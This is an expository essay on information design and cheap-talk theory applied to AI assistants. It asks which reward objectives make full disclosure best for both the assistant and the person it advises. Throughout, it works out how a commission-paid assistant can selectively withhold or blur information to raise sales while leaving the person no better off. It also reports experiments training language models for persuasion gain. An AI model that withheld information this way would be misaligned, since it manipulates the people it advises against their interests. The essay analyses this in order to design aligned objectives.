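# Assistant objectives that make full disclosure best for both the assistant and the person

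## What an adviser can withhold and what it costs the person advised

People make many decisions based on advice from someone who knows more than they do. Patients rely on doctors, savers rely on brokers, and a large part of the public now asks AI assistants the same kind of question. The adviser does not make the decision but can steer it by choosing what to mention, without giving an order or telling a lie. Economists call the adviser the sender and the person advised the receiver. When the sender is an AI system, "assistant" and "person" are plainer names.

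How much an assistant gains by withholding information depends on its objective, meaning whatever its pay or training rewards. An assistant that earns money on every sale has reasons to be vague that one with a stake in the buyer's satisfaction may not have. Statisticians and economists worked out the basic theory between the 1950s and the 2010s, and one small example illustrates most of it.

### A product that may not suit

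A person is deciding whether to buy a product. The *state* is the fact that matters to her decision but that she does not know, in this case whether the product suits her. Her *prior*, the probability she first assigns to the product suiting her, is 0.3. Buying is worth +1 to her if the product suits her and -1 if it does not, and not buying is worth 0. The assistant knows the state and sends her a *message*. She then revises her prior into a *posterior*, the probability she assigns after hearing the message. She buys if the posterior is at least one half, because below that her expected loss from buying exceeds her expected gain.

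A *disclosure policy* is a rule for what the assistant tells the person it advises in each state, and it may involve chance. *Full disclosure* is the policy of telling her everything the assistant knows that bears on her choice. Suppose she knows the assistant's policy, and the assistant earns a fixed commission on each sale, regardless of what happens to her afterwards. The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts.

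If the assistant stays silent, she has only her prior. Buying would bring her 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (-1) = -0.4 on average, so she doesn't buy and the assistant earns nothing. Under full disclosure, she buys in exactly the 30% of cases where the product suits her and gains 0.3 on average.

The assistant can earn twice that by recommending the product whenever it suits her and with probability 3/7 when it does not. It then recommends the product with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and she follows every recommendation.

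| Disclosure policy | What the assistant does | Chance of a sale | Person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Sends the same message in both states | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | Reports the state | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Commission-maximizing | Recommends always if the product suits, with probability 3/7 if it does not | 0.6 | 0 |

She has no reason to refuse the assistant's recommendation, even though she knows how the assistant arrives at it and why. Of the 0.6 probability of a recommendation, 0.3 comes from products that suit her and 0.3 from products that do not. Her posterior probability that a recommended product suits her is therefore exactly one half, and buying is worth exactly as much to her as not buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks such ties in the sender's favour, but the result barely depends on this assumption. If the assistant recommends unsuitable products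 with probability 0.4 instead of 3/7, her posterior rises to about 0.52, she strictly prefers to buy, and the probability of a sale falls only to 0.58. If it recommends them with probability one half, her posterior after a recommendation is 0.46, so she stops following recommendations and sales fall to zero.

No policy can make her buy more than 60% of the time. In every example of this kind, the posteriors of a person who updates by Bayes's rule must average out to her prior, a condition Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. She buys only at posteriors of one half or more, so if she bought more than 60% of the time, her average posterior would exceed her prior of 0.3.

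If the assistant recommends an unsuitable product with probability *q*, then for *q* up to 3/7, sales are 0.3 + 0.7*q* and her expected utility is 0.3 - 0.7*q*. Each extra sale therefore lowers her expected utility by one unit, and at *q* = 3/7 she is only as well off as if she had never asked. The assistant has not deceived her, at least in the sense that her posterior is always correct. When she declines to buy, she is certain that the product would not have suited her, but when the assistant recommends a product, she cannot tell whether the recommendation is good or bad.

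The assistant can do this to her because it knows her threshold. Suppose a second person gains 2 from a suitable product and is otherwise the same. Under the policy designed for the first person, the second gains 0.3 on average. An assistant that knew her tastes would raise *q* to 6/7, sell to her 90% of the time and reduce her average gain to zero. So under a pure commission, an assistant that knows its customer better can leave her with less.

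### Why a more informative message cannot hurt her, and when it can

An adviser can build the commission-maximizing policy from honest reports by always making a recommendation when the report is "it suits" and making one with probability 3/7 when the report is "it does not suit". Statisticians call this a *garbling*, which means replacing a message with a less informative one by adding noise to it or merging cases. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* works through another case with three possible signals. They appear with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state, and with the same probabilities in reverse in the other. Using a fair coin to reassign the middle signal to one of its neighbours leaves two signals, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in the first state and the reverse in the second. Someone who starts at even odds can reach a posterior of about 0.86 with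 the original signals, but only 0.75 with the garbled ones. No further processing of the two signals can recover the original three.

The statistician David Blackwell connected garbling to the person's welfare. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with it anything she could achieve with the other, whatever decision she faces. He showed that an experiment is always more informative, in this sense, than its garblings, and proved the converse for problems with two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof that covered experiments with infinitely many outcomes. A Bayesian who has a fixed utility function and can process any amount of information without effort therefore never expects to lose from a more informative message, because she can always ignore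 the extra information or garble the message herself.

A more informative policy never leaves the person worse off, but it may not help her. In the example, the commission-maximizing policy is more informative than silence but worth no more to her. Blackwell's ordering also doesn't rank every pair of policies. With three products on the shelf, a message that reveals whether the first is the best one and a message that reveals whether the third is the best one are not garblings of each other, and which helps more depends on the person. Full disclosure is her best policy whatever her tastes are, because every other policy is a garbling of everything the assistant knows.

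That conclusion rests on several assumptions, some of them strong. Her utility function must stay fixed while she takes the advice. Reading, understanding and remembering the message must take her no time or effort. She must also update by Bayes's rule, which many people do not do, and some people make worse decisions when they have more information.

She must also know how the assistant produces its messages, because otherwise its advice can leave her worse off than silence would. Suppose the assistant recommends the product in every case and she takes each recommendation for an honest report. She then buys every time and loses 0.4 on average. If she knew the assistant's policy, her average payoff could not fall below zero.

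Philosophers have studied the same idea from the perspective of the person gathering the evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds a forerunner of the proof in Hosiasson's 1931 paper and mentions another in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions Good's theorem needs and the people who showed what happens without them. The agent's act must not change the probability of the state, she must expect to carry out the plans she makes now, and her prior must be an ordinary probability distribution. Jack Hirshleifer warned in 1971 that other people may respond to the fact that she has learned something in ways that can leave her worse off. For example, an insurer that knows a customer has seen her genetic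 test results may offer her different terms. Most of these exceptions seem unlikely to matter to a shopper with a question about a blender. Later writers have had more trouble with the assumption that the agent's utility is fixed.

### An assistant that can commit to its policy

The product example belongs to a model that economists call Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes the order of events. The sender picks a disclosure policy, and the receiver sees it. Chance then determines the state, and the message is drawn according to the policy. The receiver sees the message and acts. A recommendation is persuasive because the sender has no choice left to make once the state is known. The 3/7 policy works because the assistant cannot secretly switch to 4/7.

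To find the sender's best policy, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot its expected payoff against the receiver's posterior. For the commission, this curve is a step that is zero below one half and one from there on. They then draw the lowest concave curve that never dips below the step. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the posterior goes from 0 to one half, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is the highest expected payoff the assistant can get. Full disclosure is the sender's best policy if the payoff curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards everywhere, and silence is best if the curve is concave. The commission's step is neither convex nor concave, and the assistant's best policy is partial disclosure.

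Commitment is a strong assumption, though some institutions come close to it. A school that publishes its grading policy has committed to a rule for turning abilities into grades. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, which stops them from redesigning it once results come in. The law binds the prosecutor in the original story, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused.

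Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, give a reason to think that a sender without such a bond may do no less harm. Their sender runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes. It cannot forge a result, but the receiver never learns how many tests it ran. In their product example, good and bad products are equally likely, and the buyer adopts only if her posterior probability that the product is good is at least three quarters. Suppose that after each test the sender has an even chance of being able to run another. It uses a test that every good product passes and that a bad product passes one time in five, runs it as often as it can, and reports a pass if there was one. Because of the repetition, a bad product gets a reported pass one time in three. The buyer allows for this, but a reported pass still raises her posterior to exactly three quarters,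 so she adopts. The sender makes the sale two thirds of the time, as often as it would with full commitment, and the buyer's expected gain is again zero.

The theorem behind the example has two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a response that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the actions it hopes to induce. A seller whose only aim is to make the sale always meets the second condition. Checkable evidence is therefore not enough to protect the buyer when the seller chooses which evidence to show.

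### An assistant that can only talk

If there is no checkable evidence either, the assistant looks at the state and makes whatever claim pays best. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages cost nothing to send, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) founded its study. An assistant paid only by commission would send any message that led her to buy, whatever the state. The message would then carry no information, her posterior would stay at 0.3, and she would not buy. Sales and her expected utility are therefore both zero. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives a sender who always wants the same action as a standard case in which no equilibrium is informative. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side gains by changing its own.) Sales would have been 0.3 if the assistant had to tell her everything, so its freedom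 to make any claim costs it money too.

Crawford and Sobel were mainly interested in milder conflicts. In their leading example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the state, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias *b*. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they want. A sender who announced exact numbers would shade them upwards, and the receiver would learn to discount them. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which interval the state lies in. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1, and the receiver answers with their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees a state of exactly 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so it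 is indifferent between the two reports. The receiver can believe the report because senders who see lower states prefer to report the low interval and those who see higher states prefer to report the high one.

The vagueness hurts both of them. In that equilibrium the person's average squared error is about 0.035, against 0.083 under silence and 0 under full disclosure. The assistant's average loss is that error plus the square of its bias, about 0.050 in total. If it could commit to full disclosure, its loss would be only 0.014, and in the committed model it would do so because its payoff curve is convex with these preferences. So a difference in goals does not always give the assistant a motive to hide things, and sometimes the problem is that the person cannot believe it. A fixed commission is a harder case, because the assistant then does better by hiding things even when the person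 can be sure of its policy. Pay that combines a commission with a share in how her purchase turns out falls somewhere between full agreement and a fixed commission.

### Which model fits an AI assistant

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue for the cheap-talk model because a language model speaks after it has read the input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. That seems right for most assistants today, but it may not stay right. A model that answers the same question for a million people is applying something like a school's grading policy. If independent auditors published how often it recommends unsuitable products, users would know the policy, roughly as the person in the committed model does. As the 3/7 example shows, this would keep them from losing money on average but would not get them the rest of the information.

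The same researchers gave eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the sender's part in Crawford and Sobel's example and told them the state, the bias and the payoff rule. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium carries about 18% of the available information, while the models' messages carried about 82%, excluding Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format too often. Most of the time, a model reported the true number plus its bias. Instructions to maximize its own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models often named the correct interval, in 20% to 99% of messages depending on the model, so they were able to be strategically vague even though they mostly weren't.

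This is only partly encouraging, because the receiver in the study was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, which had learned to subtract the bias. A person who did not know about the bias and believed the number would choose too high an action every time. The task was also an abstract exercise about numbers, with no product or customer, and the models had not been trained to win at it.

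Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built persuasion tasks from collections of human debates. The sender scores more the further the receiver's stance moves towards a target claim, much as a salesperson earns a commission. Leading models of the time already achieved high gains, and they adapted what they disclosed as the conversation went on. Cheng and You then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, with its persuasion gain as the reward. Its gains rose significantly, and the improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against. The receivers were all language models, but forty-five human participants checked a sample of transcripts and found the receivers' changes of mind broadly reasonable. This gives the set-up some support but doesn't show that people would have been moved by the same amount.

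The developer picks that reward, which is the biggest difference between AI assistants and prosecutors or salesmen. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the persuasion model could help with learning from AI systems. Eric Neyman replied that it might be the wrong framework, because "we get to choose the AI's reward function". A developer can heavily penalize an assistant for holding back part of what it knows. Neyman thought getting it to report truthfully was a much harder problem.

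But a penalty for withholding works only if someone can tell that the assistant withheld, and the person asked for advice because she did not know the state. An objective under which the assistant gains nothing by withholding would be better, because nobody would have to detect withholding. A commission does not meet this condition. Which objectives would lead the assistant to choose, for its own reasons, the disclosure policy that the person would have chosen for it?

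## Why shared goals make full disclosure best for both

The obvious candidate is an assistant that wants what the person wants. In a footnote to *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015) call full disclosure "trivially optimal" for an adviser who shares the preferences of an ordinary client. It is less obvious how closely the assistant's preferences must match the person's. They can differ a good deal if the assistant knows the state, but much less if it only has evidence about the state.

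### When the assistant knows the state

Suppose the assistant can show the person the whole state, and in every state the action that is best for her is also best for the assistant. Under full disclosure she learns the state and takes that action. The assistant then gets the highest payoff that any action could bring it in that state. A disclosure policy affects the assistant only through the actions she takes, so no other policy can do better. (If two actions tie for her, she has to break the tie the assistant's way.)

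The two utilities can otherwise look different. Suppose the assistant earns a commission of 2 on every sale plus three times the person's *realized utility*, meaning how good the outcome of her choice is for her. In the product example, it gains 5 when she buys a product that suits her and loses 1 when she buys one that does not. She weighs the two cases equally and the assistant does not, but they agree on what she should do in each. With her prior of 0.3, full disclosure earns the assistant 1.5 on average. If it also recommended unsuitable products with probability *q*, it would earn 1.5 - 0.7*q* for as long as she followed its advice. Full disclosure remains best for the assistant despite the commission, because it loses 3 from her bad outcome when she buys an unsuitable product and gains only 2 from the sale.

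### When the assistant has only evidence

An assistant rarely knows whether a product will suit someone, because it has only reviews, specifications and what that person has told it. Suppose a second product suits her with probability 0.6, and the assistant has a test result for it. The result is equally likely to be good, which raises the probability to 0.9, or bad, which lowers it to 0.3. The assistant's payoff is the same as before.

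If the assistant reports the result, she buys only when the result is good. Her expected utility is 0.4, and the assistant earns 2.2 on average. If the assistant says nothing, she always buys, because the 0.6 chance that the product suits her is above her threshold of one half. Her expected utility falls to 0.2, and the assistant's average earnings rise to 2.6. Their interests still agree when a product certainly suits her or certainly does not, but they conflict when it has a 0.3 chance of suiting her. Buying it is then worth -0.4 to her and +0.8 to the assistant, which gains from a sale whenever the probability exceeds one sixth.

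Any disagreement about an uncertain prospect can give the assistant the same reason to withhold evidence. Suppose that under one belief the person would choose A but the assistant would prefer B, and that under another she would firmly choose B. Suppose also that a test nearly always leads her to the second belief and occasionally to the first. If the assistant withholds the result, her belief stays close to the second and she always chooses B. Withholding makes no difference in the common case, where she would choose B anyway, and gets the assistant its preferred choice in the rare one. So full disclosure is the assistant's best policy for all evidence it might hold only if the two agree on the best action at every belief.

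### What agreement on every gamble requires

What this requires of the assistant's utility is easiest to see under a slightly stronger condition, that the assistant and the person rank every pair of actions the same way at every belief. For any actions A and B, the expected gain from switching from B to A must then have the same sign for both of them, whatever the probabilities.

Suppose A is better for the person in some states and B in others. Pick a state in which she gains *x* by switching to A and another in which she loses *y*. If she gives the first state probability *y*/(*x* + *y*) and the second probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), her expected gain is zero, so the assistant's must be zero too. If the assistant gains *g* in the first state and *h* in the second, then *yg* + *xh* = 0, or *g*/*x* = *h*/(-*y*). The ratio of the assistant's gain to hers is therefore the same in both states,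 and it is positive because they agree when the state is certain. Repeating this for other pairs gives the same ratio, *k*, in every state where she gains or loses by switching. In states where she is indifferent between the actions, so is the assistant.

With three or more actions, each pair might have its own *k*. But gains add up. For both parties, the gain from switching from C to A is the gain from C to B plus the gain from B to A. Unless the person's own gains from these switches are proportional to each other across states, the sums can match only if *k* is the same for every pair. The assistant's utility from action *a* in state *s* must then be

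*v*(*a*, *s*) = *k* × *u*(*a*, *s*) + *c*(*s*),

where *u* is the person's utility, *k* is a positive number and *c* depends on the state but not on what she does.

The pay scheme with the commission fails this test. Her gains from buying are +1 and -1, and the assistant's are +5 and -1, so the ratios of its gains to hers are 5 and 1. If the developer drops the commission, the assistant's gains become +3 and -3, and both ratios are 3.

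Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, prove the general result for games, where the other players' strategies take the place of the state. The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities, and assumes both the condition on proportional gains and that no action is worse than another in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, start from a person's ranking of her actions at every belief and give conditions under which these rankings determine her utility almost uniquely.

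The term *c*(*s*) does not affect which disclosure policy is best for the assistant. A clinic's assistant, for example, might earn more in a bad flu season whatever its patients decide, but no message can change the season, so this income is the same on average under every policy. The requirement on *u* is much stricter, because the assistant has to share in the person's utility and not just in something that usually goes with it, such as money. *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure* (Catonini and Stepanov, 2023) gives an example in which a principal knows how productive an agent's effort will be. They divide the output in a fixed proportion, but the agent alone bears the cost of the effort. A sufficiently risk-averse agent works less when he learns that his effort will be more productive, because he reaches a comfortable income sooner. A risk-neutral principal wants more effort in exactly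 those cases, so full disclosure is unlikely to be the principal's best policy, even though both are paid from the same output.

Full disclosure doesn't require the assistant and the person to agree on every pair of actions, because only the best action matters. One of Morris and Ui's examples, retold with investments, shows this. Fund A gains 1 in a boom, loses 1 in a flat market and loses 2 in a slump. Fund B loses 2, loses 1 and gains 1, and cash always returns 0. Suppose the assistant counts fund B's gains and losses three times as heavily as the person does. The two funds never both have a positive expected return, so the choice is always between one fund and cash, and tripling B's returns does not change the sign of its expected return. The assistant and the person therefore agree on the best action at every belief, though no single *k* relates their utilities.

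But that agreement depends on which options the person has. If she cannot hold cash and the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, she expects to lose 0.8 on fund A and 0.5 on fund B, so she prefers B. The assistant counts the loss on B as 1.5 and prefers A. A developer rarely knows which options a person will have when asking for advice, which is a good reason to aim for the stricter condition.

### Why finer messages never hurt an aligned assistant

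With the person's utility built into its own in this way, an assistant never loses by making its messages more informative. For any fixed action, its expected payoff is a linear function of the person's posterior, because it is an average of the payoffs in each state weighted by their probabilities. She picks the action with the highest expected utility for her, which is also the action with the highest expected payoff for the assistant. The assistant's value at a posterior *p* is therefore

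*V*(*p*) = max over *a* of Σ *p*(*s*) *v*(*a*, *s*),

the highest of several straight lines at each point. Such a curve is always convex, so full disclosure is the assistant's best policy.

The second product illustrates this. If the assistant earns three times her realized utility and no commission, its value is zero until her posterior *p* reaches one half and 6*p* - 3 from there on. If the assistant stays silent, her posterior stays at 0.6 and the assistant's value is 0.6. Disclosing the test result moves her posterior to 0.3 or 0.9, where the assistant's value is 0 or 2.4, for an average of 1.2. With the commission added back, the assistant's value when she buys becomes 6*p* - 1. The assistant would like her to buy from one sixth upward, but she waits until one half, and silence was profitable because the assistant's value jumps there from 0 to 2.

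We can also see the result without drawing the curve. Suppose the assistant splits one message into two more precise ones. If the person still takes the old action after both, the average payoffs do not change. If she takes a different action after one of them, it is because that action is better for her given what she now knows, and because their goals are shared, it is better for the assistant too. The assistant can repeat this step until it has told her everything.

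The argument assumes that the assistant and the person start from the same prior and that the person updates by Bayes's rule. *Inform and persuade* (2026) gives some reason to think the conclusion can hold without the second assumption. It models a benevolent expert who chooses the evidence for someone who misreads it or overlooks part of the decision. One example is a clinician choosing between a simple test and an accurate laboratory test for an enzyme deficiency that makes some malaria drugs dangerous. A more informative test can leave a patient who makes such mistakes worse off, but full disclosure is still the best policy in the model.

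Agreement is also sufficient but not necessary for full disclosure. Catonini and Stepanov give a weaker sufficient condition. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) studies when a sender with its own goals discloses everything.

### Disclosure or a bare recommendation

An aligned assistant never loses by telling the person everything, but it may not gain either. Suppose the person is choosing between two treatments. Treatment A is worth 1 - *w* × *s* to her, where *s* is the severity of a side effect and *w* is how much she minds it. The severity is 0, 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and the assistant knows which. Treatment B is worth 0.5 whatever the severity.

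If the assistant knows that *w* is 1, it knows that A is worth 1, 0.6 or 0 to her, depending on the severity. It can report the severity, or it can say "take A" in the first two cases and "take B" in the third. She gets the same treatment in every state either way, so neither of them cares which policy the assistant uses. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can replace any disclosure policy with one that only recommends actions. The receiver will follow the recommendations and act as she would have done before, so alignment permits full disclosure but doesn't require it.

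A training reward that slightly favours short answers would be enough to break this tie and lead an aligned assistant to give only the recommendation. For some people, that would even be the better policy. Lipnowski and Mathevet show that recommending an action is enough for a patient who dislikes information in itself but can still use it.

Private tastes tip it the other way. Suppose the assistant knows only that *w* is somewhere between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and gives the recommendation that suits the average person, whose *w* is 1. It again says "take A" when the severity is 0 or 0.4. Someone who hears this expects a severity of 0.2, at which A is worth at least 0.6 even to a person with a *w* of 2, so everybody takes A. When the severity is really 0.4, everyone with a *w* above 1.25 would have been better off with B. They make up 37.5% of people, and those who mind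 the side effect most lose 0.3 each. Averaged over everyone, the loss is

½ ∫ (0.4*w* - 0.5) d*w*, taken from 1.25 to 2, or about 0.056.

When the severity is 1, the loss depends on whether people know the assistant's policy. The assistant says "take B" only in that case, so a person who knows the policy can infer the severity and will take A anyway if her *w* is below 0.5. If people simply obey, they lose another 0.063 on average in that state. An assistant that shares each person's utility has the same losses, so it does strictly better by reporting the severity and letting each person choose.

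The assistant could instead ask her how much she minds side effects. She has no reason to lie to an aligned assistant, and a recommendation based on a truthful answer would do as well as full disclosure. But many people would struggle to put a number on *w*, and reporting the severity makes the question unnecessary. Even a sender whose goals differ from the receiver's may gain nothing by asking. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in a class of problems with two actions, a single policy for everyone can achieve whatever messages tailored to the receiver's stated type can.

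Private tastes do not always favour disclosure, however. In *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026), a firm uses an AI system to inform workers who have information of their own to report. When their goals are sufficiently aligned and the firm already knows the workers' preferences, telling them everything is optimal. If the firm does not know their preferences, the system sometimes merges neighbouring states into one message, because some precise messages would leave one type of worker better off hiding what he wants. The single person choosing a treatment does not face this problem, since nobody else needs to learn her *w*.

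### Penalizing silence instead

Building a person's utility into an assistant is hard. Heavily penalizing the assistant for withholding information, as Neyman proposed to Tadepalli, may look easier.

In a standard economic argument, described in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), the person herself imposes the penalty for concealment. Suppose the sender can prove what it knows and cannot fake a proof, but may stay silent. If the receiver treats silence as the worst possible news, the sender gains nothing by concealing what it knows. A seller on pure commission then shows the proof whenever the product suits the buyer, and she correctly reads silence as a sign that it does not. She therefore learns everything, even though the seller does not care about her. But the paper also gives conditions under which the same game has many other equilibria, which come close to any outcome that a sender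 could have produced by committing in advance to what it would reveal. In some of these outcomes, the buyer gains nothing from the advice.

The argument also requires her to know that the seller has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* drops this assumption. A seller with bad news can then pass for one with inconclusive findings, and some information always stays hidden in equilibrium. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.6, a seller on pure commission that has proof of the state only some of the time will show good news and hide bad news. If it has proof less than one time in three, her posterior after silence is still above one half, so she buys even when the seller knows that the product will not suit her.

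A developer who fines an assistant for withholding faces the same difficulty of establishing what it knew. Fining every "I don't know" avoids that inquiry, but then an ignorant assistant does best by making something up, and most of what an assistant tells people comes without proof. Neyman also pointed out that the developer would have to define the possible states in advance, which he expected to be practically impossible in most cases. Nobody could list them for the question of whether to take a job in another city, for example. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) can stipulate them because it is theoretical. Its state is a string of bits and the user's utility is the number she guesses correctly, so it is possible to calculate how much utility a misaligned assistant must leave her.

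Charlie Steiner, who also answered Tadepalli, doubted that rewarding an AI for the beliefs it produces would help much outside simple cases, because the developer would already need to know which beliefs are good. This objection doesn't apply to an assistant that shares the person's utility. Its payoff is convex because of how she chooses, so nobody has to decide beforehand what she should believe. The developer still has to get her utility, or something close enough to it, into the assistant's reward.

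## How far goals may differ before information is withheld

### A share of the outcome plus a commission

How closely the assistant's reward has to match the person's utility depends largely on how often her options are nearly tied. Suppose, for example, that the assistant earns *k* times her realized utility plus a commission *c* on each sale.

In the two-state product example, selling the person an unsuitable product costs the assistant *k* and brings in *c*. If *c* is at most *k*, the assistant gains nothing from such a sale, and full disclosure is its best policy. If *c* is even slightly larger than *k*, every unsuitable sale is profitable. The assistant then recommends unsuitable products as often as she will tolerate, and her expected utility falls from 0.3 to 0, as under a pure commission.

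The fall is this abrupt because every product is worth either +1 or -1 to her. Suppose instead that a product's value *x* is equally likely to be anything from -1 to 1, and that the assistant knows it. She wants to buy whatever is worth more than 0. The assistant profits from a sale whenever *kx* + *c* is positive, so it recommends everything above -*c*/*k*. As long as *c* is below *k*, she follows the advice, because the average recommended product is worth (1 - *c*/*k*)/2 to her. Her expected utility is

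½ ∫ *x* d*x*, taken from -*c*/*k* to 1, or (1 - (*c*/*k*)²)/4,

against 1/4 under full disclosure. The table sets *k* to 1.

| *c*/*k* | Products she buys but should refuse | Her expected utility | Her loss | Assistant's pay under full disclosure | Assistant's pay under its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.24 | 4% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1875 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.5625 |
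| 1 | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Her loss grows with the square of *c*/*k* because a larger commission leads to more bad recommendations, and the added ones are worse than those before. At a ratio of 0.2, the bad purchases are all products she nearly wanted, and she loses an average of 0.1 on each. At 0.5, there are two and a half times as many bad purchases, and she loses two and a half times as much on each, on average.

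The assistant gains little from small distortions. At a ratio of 0.2, its payoff rises only from 0.35 to 0.36, so a training reward that slightly favoured complete answers could remove the incentive to distort.

Strictly speaking, any commission in this example gives the assistant a reason to blur something, whereas with two states full disclosure is best for it at any commission up to *k*. The difference comes from the gap between her threshold and the best product she ought to refuse. If that product is worth -*g* to her, the assistant has no reason to blur anything until *c* exceeds *gk*. A product's worth is its expected value to her given everything the assistant knows. In the previous section, the product with the bad test result was worth -0.4 to her and *c*/*k* was two thirds, which is more than 0.4, so the assistant wanted to sell it.

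These figures also assume the assistant knows exactly what will make her buy. Kolotilin and colleagues note in *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* that their model also covers a yes-or-no choice by someone whose threshold the sender cannot see. Suppose she buys when the product's expected value exceeds *t*, the value of her next best option, and *t* is equally likely to be anything from -1 to 1. The chance of a sale then rises linearly with the value she expects. Merging a good product with a bad one lowers sales of the first by as much as it raises sales of the second, so the commission gives the assistant no reason to merge them. If the assistant can commit to its policy, full disclosure is best for it however large *c* is.

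If thresholds are instead normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the assistant's expected payoff is convex in the value she expects only if *c*/*k* is at most σ². The largest allowed ratio is therefore 1 when σ is 1, 0.25 when σ is 0.5, and 0.04 when σ is 0.2. The better an assistant can predict what a person will accept, the smaller its commission must be to keep it from withholding information.

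### Decisions about how much

Many decisions are about amounts, such as how much to save or how hard to work. For such decisions, Catonini and Stepanov give a condition that depends only on the two utility functions. The state *s* and the action *a* are numbers within fixed limits. In every state, the person's utility *u* is strictly concave in her action, with a single peak. The assistant's utility *v* can be any function that is smooth in the action. The assistant commits to a disclosure policy and cannot pay her to choose a particular action.

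Write *u′* and *v′* for the change in each party's utility per unit of action, and *u″* for the curvature of hers, which is negative. Full disclosure is the assistant's best policy if, for any states *s*₁ and *s*₂ and any actions *a*₁ < *a*₂,

*u′*(*a*₁, *s*₁) < 0 < *u′*(*a*₂, *s*₂) implies *v′*(*a*₁, *s*₁)/(-*u″*(*a*₁, *s*₁)) ≤ *v′*(*a*₂, *s*₂)/(-*u″*(*a*₂, *s*₂)).

Ignoring curvature, this means a higher action must be worth at least as much to the assistant when the person wants to go higher as when she wants to go lower. The assistant may still want a higher action than she does in every state.

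The proof starts with a message that leaves her unsure between two states. In *s*₁ she would choose a low action and in *s*₂ a high one, and the message gives them probabilities π₁ and π₂. She settles on a compromise *a*\* at which the two pulls cancel:

π₁*u′*(*a*\*, *s*₁) + π₂*u′*(*a*\*, *s*₂) = 0.

If the assistant reveals the state, the person chooses an action below *a*\* in *s*₁ and above *a*\* in *s*₂. An assistant that prefers higher actions benefits from revealing the state if its gain in *s*₂ exceeds its loss in *s*₁, with each weighted by the probability of that state.

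The two moves usually differ in length, which makes them hard to compare step by step. Catonini and Stepanov therefore measure each move by how much of her weighted marginal utility it uses up. At the compromise, her weighted marginal utilities in the two states are equal and opposite, and each falls to zero at her best action for that state, so both moves use up the same amount. Using up one unit changes the assistant's utility by *v′*/(-*u″*). If that ratio is never lower on the upward move than on the downward move, the assistant does at least as well by revealing the state. A message that covers many states can be split into a two-state message and a remainder without changing her action, and the argument then applies to the two-state part.

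The condition holds when the two utilities are identical, and also when the sender has a fixed bias *b*, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. In the second case the ratio is *s* - *a* + *b*, and *b* drops out of the comparison, so the sender would commit to full disclosure if it could. A commission also biases the assistant by a constant amount in one direction, but it does harm when a small change in belief makes the person switch from not buying to buying.

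### When good news lowers effort

Disclosure stops being optimal when news moves the person in the opposite direction from the one the assistant wants. In Catonini and Stepanov's example of a principal and an agent who share output, mentioned in the previous section, these directions can agree or conflict. Suppose output is productivity times the square root of effort, the two split it equally, and productivity is 1 or 8 with equal probability.

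The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses value to someone. Suppose productivity is equally likely to be 1 or 8. An agent whose coefficient is one half puts in an effort of 1/2 when he learns that productivity is 1, and an effort of 1 when he learns that it is 8. Average output is then 4.25, compared with about 3.47 if he learns nothing. An agent whose coefficient is 2 puts in an effort of 1 when he learns that productivity is 1, and only 1/2 when he learns that it is 8, so disclosure lowers average output from about 3.71 to 2.5. A principal who cares only about average income would tell the first agent everything, but would rather tell the second nothing than everything.

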